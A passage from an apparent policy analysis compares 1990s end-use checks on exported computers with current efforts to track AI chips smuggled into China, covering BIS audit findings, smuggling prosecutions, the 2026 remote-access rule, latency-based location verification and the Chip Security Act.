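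The reasons for missing checks are easier to compare. In 1998, nearly all the missing checks in China were due to China's terms. In 2026, the auditors attributed the 23 missing checks to the bureau's management. But the 1997 law had required officials to account for every fast computer, whereas the 642 checks are only those the bureau chose to approve. The bureau had little reason to approve visits that the 180-day limit ruled out, so such visits would not appear among the missing checks.

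### How officials choose whom to visit

With so few visits, which buyers officials visit matters more than how many they visit. If 1,000 of the 1.9 million exports in fiscal 2023 had been diverted and officials had chosen their 238 checks at random, they would have had about a 12 percent chance of picking even one diverted shipment.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, published in May 2026, describes how the bureau chooses which transactions to check. The May audit concerns goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, but the June audit cites it for the selection method in general. Export compliance specialists in Washington search shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for suspicious transactions. They propose a check, a supervisor approves it, and an officer abroad arranges the visit with the embassy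 and the foreign government.

The auditors interviewed the eight specialists responsible for the Russia-related checks. The bureau issues targeting guidelines every year, but most of the eight did not say that they used them, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist looked at transactions 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. Such searches would be of little use in mainland China, where officials have only 180 days to request a visit. None of the specialists had formally assessed which shipments were riskiest or recorded why they chose the ones they did.

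They did most of this work by hand, using spreadsheets and searching millions of records. A senior official compared it to looking for a needle in a haystack. Some new specialists lacked the security clearance to search certain databases, so experienced colleagues gave them extracts. The inspector general had criticized inconsistent selection in 2020 as well. The bureau responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

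Experienced specialists may recognize a suspicious shipment without a written method, so their choices were not necessarily bad. But unless they record their reasoning, the bureau cannot learn which methods help find violations and which waste visits.

Auditors counted 676 Russia-related checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, including those that officials attempted but could not finish.

| Result | Checks | Share |
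|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable (signs of a violation) | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified (officials could not complete the check) | 94 | 14% |

The bureau argued that the checks worked, since almost 20 percent of them had not been favorable. That figure combines 38 unfavorable checks with 94 unverified ones, and only the unfavorable checks found signs of a violation. An unverified check can still be useful, for instance if it shows that the buyer has no office at the address it gave, but only if someone acts on it. For 15 of the 94 unverified checks, nobody had added the party to the Watch List, and for another 23 it took more than a year. In one case, a company did not respond to the bureau and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended putting the company on the Unverified List, but nobody in Washington followed up.

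The auditors also examined the paperwork for 157 of the checks, including all 132 that were not favorable. In 111 cases the tracking system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. The specialists later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's report. Because most of the sampled checks were not favorable, the share of missing records may be lower among all 676 checks. Still, supervisors make the final decision on a rating, and some had done so without seeing the photographs or documents the officer collected.

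The inspector general recommended that the bureau determine how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. The bureau refused, saying a fixed number would be arbitrary and encourage hurried visits. Officials in the 1990s had made a similar complaint about the duty to visit every computer. But the inspector general had asked for a risk assessment, and the bureau already sets yearly targets for the number of checks.

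### The inspectors

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad, three of which it had opened in 2022. Special agents also traveled in pairs from the United States to countries that no officer covered. They and other officials carried out most of the 2,988 end-use checks that the tracking system recorded worldwide in those two years.

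The bureau said the officers abroad did most of the checks. If the 12 people did at least half, each averaged more than 60 a year. The two officers in China had each averaged fewer than 30 a year from 2016 to 2021. The periods differ, and the pandemic affected the earlier one, but the gap suggests that China's terms limited visits there more than a shortage of staff did.

In June 2025 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department improve its workforce planning for export controls. By May 2026 Congress had provided extra money to hire export control officers for places with too little coverage, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The bureau was also planning to replace its old computer systems and had begun work on automated tools for choosing checks, though these depended on funding. Better tools could help the bureau choose which Chinese companies to visit, but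 more officers could increase visits in mainland China only if MOFCOM agreed to admit them and schedule the extra checks.

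## What the record implies for tracking AI chips

The bureau that checked on exported American computers in the 1990s now has to find out where American AI chips go. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them there anyway. The computer checks are probably the closest precedent, because both tasks involve tracing dual-use computing hardware that private companies have sold and that is kept in buildings officials can enter only with permission.

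### Rival precedents

James A. Lewis, in *H200*, argues against chip controls by comparing them to the 1990s controls on computers. He recalls that buyers got around the MTOPS limits by combining weaker chips, and that officials had to keep raising the limits as chips improved. Both points are about the limits, so they would hold even if every post-shipment visit had worked perfectly.

Other writers start from the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw on the history of CoCom, the allied export-control body. They argue that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not use the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies can. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* gives a more favorable account of CoCom, concluding that it worked even though officials at the time constantly complained that it did not. It describes the difficulty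 of enforcement as the most important parallel with today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, as its model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows from nuclear and chemical arms control, proposing tamper-evident cameras in data centers and supervised disposal of old chips.

The 1990s checks are the best evidence of what American officials can learn about an individual machine in a country that has made them no commitments. CoCom is a better guide to whether allies will go along with American controls, but it offers little help in finding a machine after delivery. Nuclear inspectors get closer to the equipment than Commerce Department agents ever did, but they work under treaties, and no treaty covers AI chips.

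*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 study, supports the comparison with the 1990s, although it does not make that comparison itself. According to the study, chip controls assume that someone can check users and uses after a sale, detect diversion through other countries, block access through cloud services, and stop buyers from combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The 1990s counterparts were the post-shipment visits, the server that went through Hong Kong to Changsha, remote access, and clusters.

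### What reaches China

The controls apply to the most powerful data-center chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. China may not buy Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, according to the House Select Committee on China in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026). (A different committee investigated computer exports in 1998.) Chinese companies can lawfully buy some chips that fall just below the performance limit.

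The H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, lies between the two. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licenses to sell the H200 to China. It now decides case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards against unauthorized remote use. Early reports suggested that more than 400,000 H200s might reach Chinese companies. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that only "a small quantity" had been sold, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

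Smuggling is harder to measure. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that such estimates come from statistical models built on a little over ten known schemes. Nobody knows whether half of all smuggling is hidden, which would make the true total twice the known amount, or 90 percent, which would make it ten times.

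The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of computing equipment using restricted Nvidia chips has reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Divided among 450,000 chips, that would be about 3,300 watts each, well above what one chip needs even with its share of the server and cooling. SemiAnalysis is therefore probably counting many more than 450,000 chips, perhaps over a longer period.

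The House Select Committee on China lists the main criminal cases. Most of the details are allegations that prosecutors have still to prove.

| Date | Alleged method | Value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A shell company in Singapore posed as the user of Dell and Super Micro servers | Not given |
| August 2025 | A front company in California sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
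| November 2025 | A Florida real estate company exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China |
| December 2025 | Warehouse workers relabeled chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters" | At least $160 million |
| March 2026 | A co-founder of Super Micro and two associates used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors | $2.5 billion |
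| March 2026 | Three people tried to order 750 servers through Thai front companies | $170 million |

The 750 servers would have cost about $227,000 each. Without adjusting for inflation, that is almost exactly the average price of the computers in the 1998 notices for China. But this single order covers almost twice as many machines as all tier 3 countries bought in the first year of the 1997 law.

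Smuggled AI chips go to Russia as well as China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the routes to China, and found that the buyers included universities.

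### How far the two cases match

| | Computers in the late 1990s | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 390 sold to tier 3 in the first year of the law | Over 450,000 smuggled into China in two years, on one estimate |
| Route | From the manufacturer, or through a reseller or two | Often through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller |
| Declared destination | China for about half | Often Southeast Asia in the known smuggling cases |
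| Performance limits | Ordinary office computers overtook them | Officials relaxed them for an older data center chip |
| Weaker parts | Exporters rated an office-network cluster by its fastest computer | Large AI systems consist of many linked chips anyway |
| Use from elsewhere | Inspectors asked about it | Licenses required for large-scale use since November 2026 |

The difference in numbers matters less than it seems because companies install chips by the thousand, so officials would not have to visit 450,000 chips one at a time. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. In 1998, teams made an average of 17 visits per trip. If a team visited 17 data centers with 20,000 chips each, it would cover 340,000 chips in one trip.

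Inspectors could open a random sample of servers instead of every one. If a site has 2,500 servers with eight chips each, and 5 percent of the servers are dummies, opening 60 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves, and someone on the team would have to know what a real server looks like inside. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, auditors who only counted cabinets would have found nothing wrong.

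Resellers are a bigger problem than they were in the 1990s, when an inspector could usually start from the manufacturer's own record of the sale, though some of those records ended with a distributor. An AI chip may change hands several times before it reaches a data center, and Feldgoise pointed out that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American investigators have less power to stop a shipment. In some cases they have hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can lead investigators to a warehouse, but it can't locate the chips after the packaging is thrown away.

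Inspectors now depend somewhat less on the Chinese government than they did in 1998, when MOFTEC controlled access to the computers in China. Smuggled AI servers often have a declared address in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, and an official can visit that address and discover that a server is missing without Beijing's permission. Tracing the server into China is harder. The House committee quotes a letter from members of Congress about chipmaking equipment, which complains that visits in China take weeks or months to arrange and that Chinese security personnel escort the visitors.

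Lewis's two points apply to AI chips unevenly. The old limits collapsed because any office could buy a computer that exceeded them. Ordinary office work doesn't require a chip like the H200, and officials relaxed the rule for it as part of a deal that gave the US government 25 percent of the sales revenue. Limits on AI chips can therefore loosen too, but so far they have done so more for political and commercial reasons than for technical ones.

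His point about combining weaker chips is stronger now than it was in the 1990s, when clusters handled many problems badly. Today's largest AI models are trained on thousands of linked chips. FDD describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the other American chips that China may buy, so in theory six of those could replace one H200. The buyer would pay for more electricity and lose some speed moving data between the chips, but inspectors visiting the data center would find only lawful hardware.

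### Chinese companies in foreign data centers

In 1998, inspectors already had to ask whether outsiders, such as weapons laboratories, could use a computer remotely. More recently, Chinese AI companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia and used them from China. Alibaba was reportedly training its Qwen models this way. A traditional visit would have produced a favorable result, because the chips were at the locations listed in the paperwork.

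The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The license requirement for chips depended on who owned them. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But a Malaysian company could legally import the same chips and rent them to the Chinese one.

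A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from circumventing the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries." The details below come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Like MTOPS, TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. It equals trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations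 per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H200s. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance was reportedly using would provide about 47 times that much computing power even if each were only as fast as an H200.

Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. That change of use needs a license, even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites does not avoid the requirement if the sites are networked to work as a unit, because the rule applies to the combined performance of "linked data centers." Officials have reversed the approach of the 1990s, when they gave twenty servers on an office network the same rating as one server.

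A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, since each operator would be under the limit. Those chips would be useful for running finished models but much less useful for training a large one. If the company linked the sites to train a single model, their chips would presumably be counted together toward the limit.

Data centers already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies. No such requirement applied to Hong Kong when Sun's server passed through it.

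Like the 1996 system, the new rule depends on what a seller or data center operator knows about the customer. This is a weakness because a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them. An inspector in the server room cannot see who is renting the chips. To find out, he would have to examine contracts, payments and user accounts, much as inspectors could once examine logs under a safeguard plan.

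By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The firm thinks Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and use foreign data centers to run the finished models. The delays and cancellations are good evidence that companies took the rule seriously. They are much weaker evidence that officials can detect a company that ignores the rule, because the deadline for existing customers had not yet passed.

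### Finding a chip by timing a signal

A visit could show where a machine was only on the day of the visit. Researchers now want to determine location from the chip itself. The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The signature shows that the answer came from the exported chip and not from a cheap computer next door. The server then turns the delay into a distance:

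greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in empty space. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that is supposed to be across the border in Malaysia and gets an answer after 10 milliseconds. The signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

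| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by fiber | Greatest distance at full light speed | Rules out Hainan and mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A 30-millisecond delay does not show that the chip is in China, because a busy network or a roundabout route may have slowed the answer. A smuggler can slow an answer down but cannot speed it up, so a short delay is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a long one is only a reason to look further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method as harder to fake than GPS for this reason. The method is far less precise than GPS, but export officials mainly need to know the country. IAPS also judged that it could work through software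 alone, at fairly low cost.

Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared timed signals with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip. They judged that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to rely on. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. This result still depends on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held across so many scenarios, it probably does not depend on one particular guess about costs or smuggling.

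Timed signals would have solved the most basic problem of 1998, when officials had a list of the fast computers in China but could visit almost none of them. They could have checked every machine's location as often as they liked, without sending an agent or waiting for an invitation. A buyer could not have lent a computer abroad between visits without being detected.

The method would also help officials choose whom to visit, a choice the bureau's specialists still make largely by hand. Suppose 100,000 chips should be in Malaysia, and smugglers have taken 100 of them, which no longer respond. Another 1,000 don't respond because their owners have switched them off for repairs. If officials check unresponsive chips at random, one in 11 will be a smuggled one, compared with one in 1,000 if they choose from all 100,000. They would still need to inspect in person, which CSET recommends for this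 kind of follow-up.

A timed signal does not reveal what a chip computes. In-person visits were better for this, because an agent could at least talk to the people using the machine. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes checks on a chip's location from checks on who has access to it and checks on what they use it for. Timed signals can only check location.

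### The Chip Security Act and its critics

As of early December 2026, no American law required exported chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would add that requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and in November the act was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

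The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose timed signals, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or statements from companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman says she has no legal background, but the experience of the 1990s supports her objection. If the department chose only scheduled audits and company statements, it would repeat the two methods that worked worst then.

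In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, answered in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

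The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because engineers can be sure that a chip is able to answer a signal while their trade association doubts that the system will work across millions of chips and many resellers. The objection that the system is untested is also weak, since it comes from companies that could run the tests. Nvidia took a partial step in December 2025, when it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, and customers who smuggle chips would presumably not turn it on.

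Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good argument against relying on location to enforce the November rule, but it does not apply to a chip that is found in Shenzhen when its papers list Singapore.

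China would probably repeat its 1990s objections about sovereignty and the security of its computers, because a chip that regularly responds to an American server would raise the same suspicions. Supporters of tracking can reply that the response need only contain a signature, and that a company or a neutral body could run the servers. This probably would not satisfy Beijing, but its consent matters little for smuggled chips, because if a chip that should be in Malaysia stops responding from there, officials already have a reason to investigate.

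Verifying the location of chips that Chinese companies buy legally, such as the H200, depends heavily on consent. The United States already knows that these chips are in China, but response times to a server in Singapore could not show whether a chip was in a Shanghai data center or a military institute across town. A server in Shanghai might be slightly more useful, since a response within a tenth of a millisecond would place the chip within 10 kilometers by fiber, but China would have to allow the server, and real networks are rarely that fast. Otherwise, officials would have to visit. Kessler told Congress in July that H200 buyers had been required to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any had taken place.
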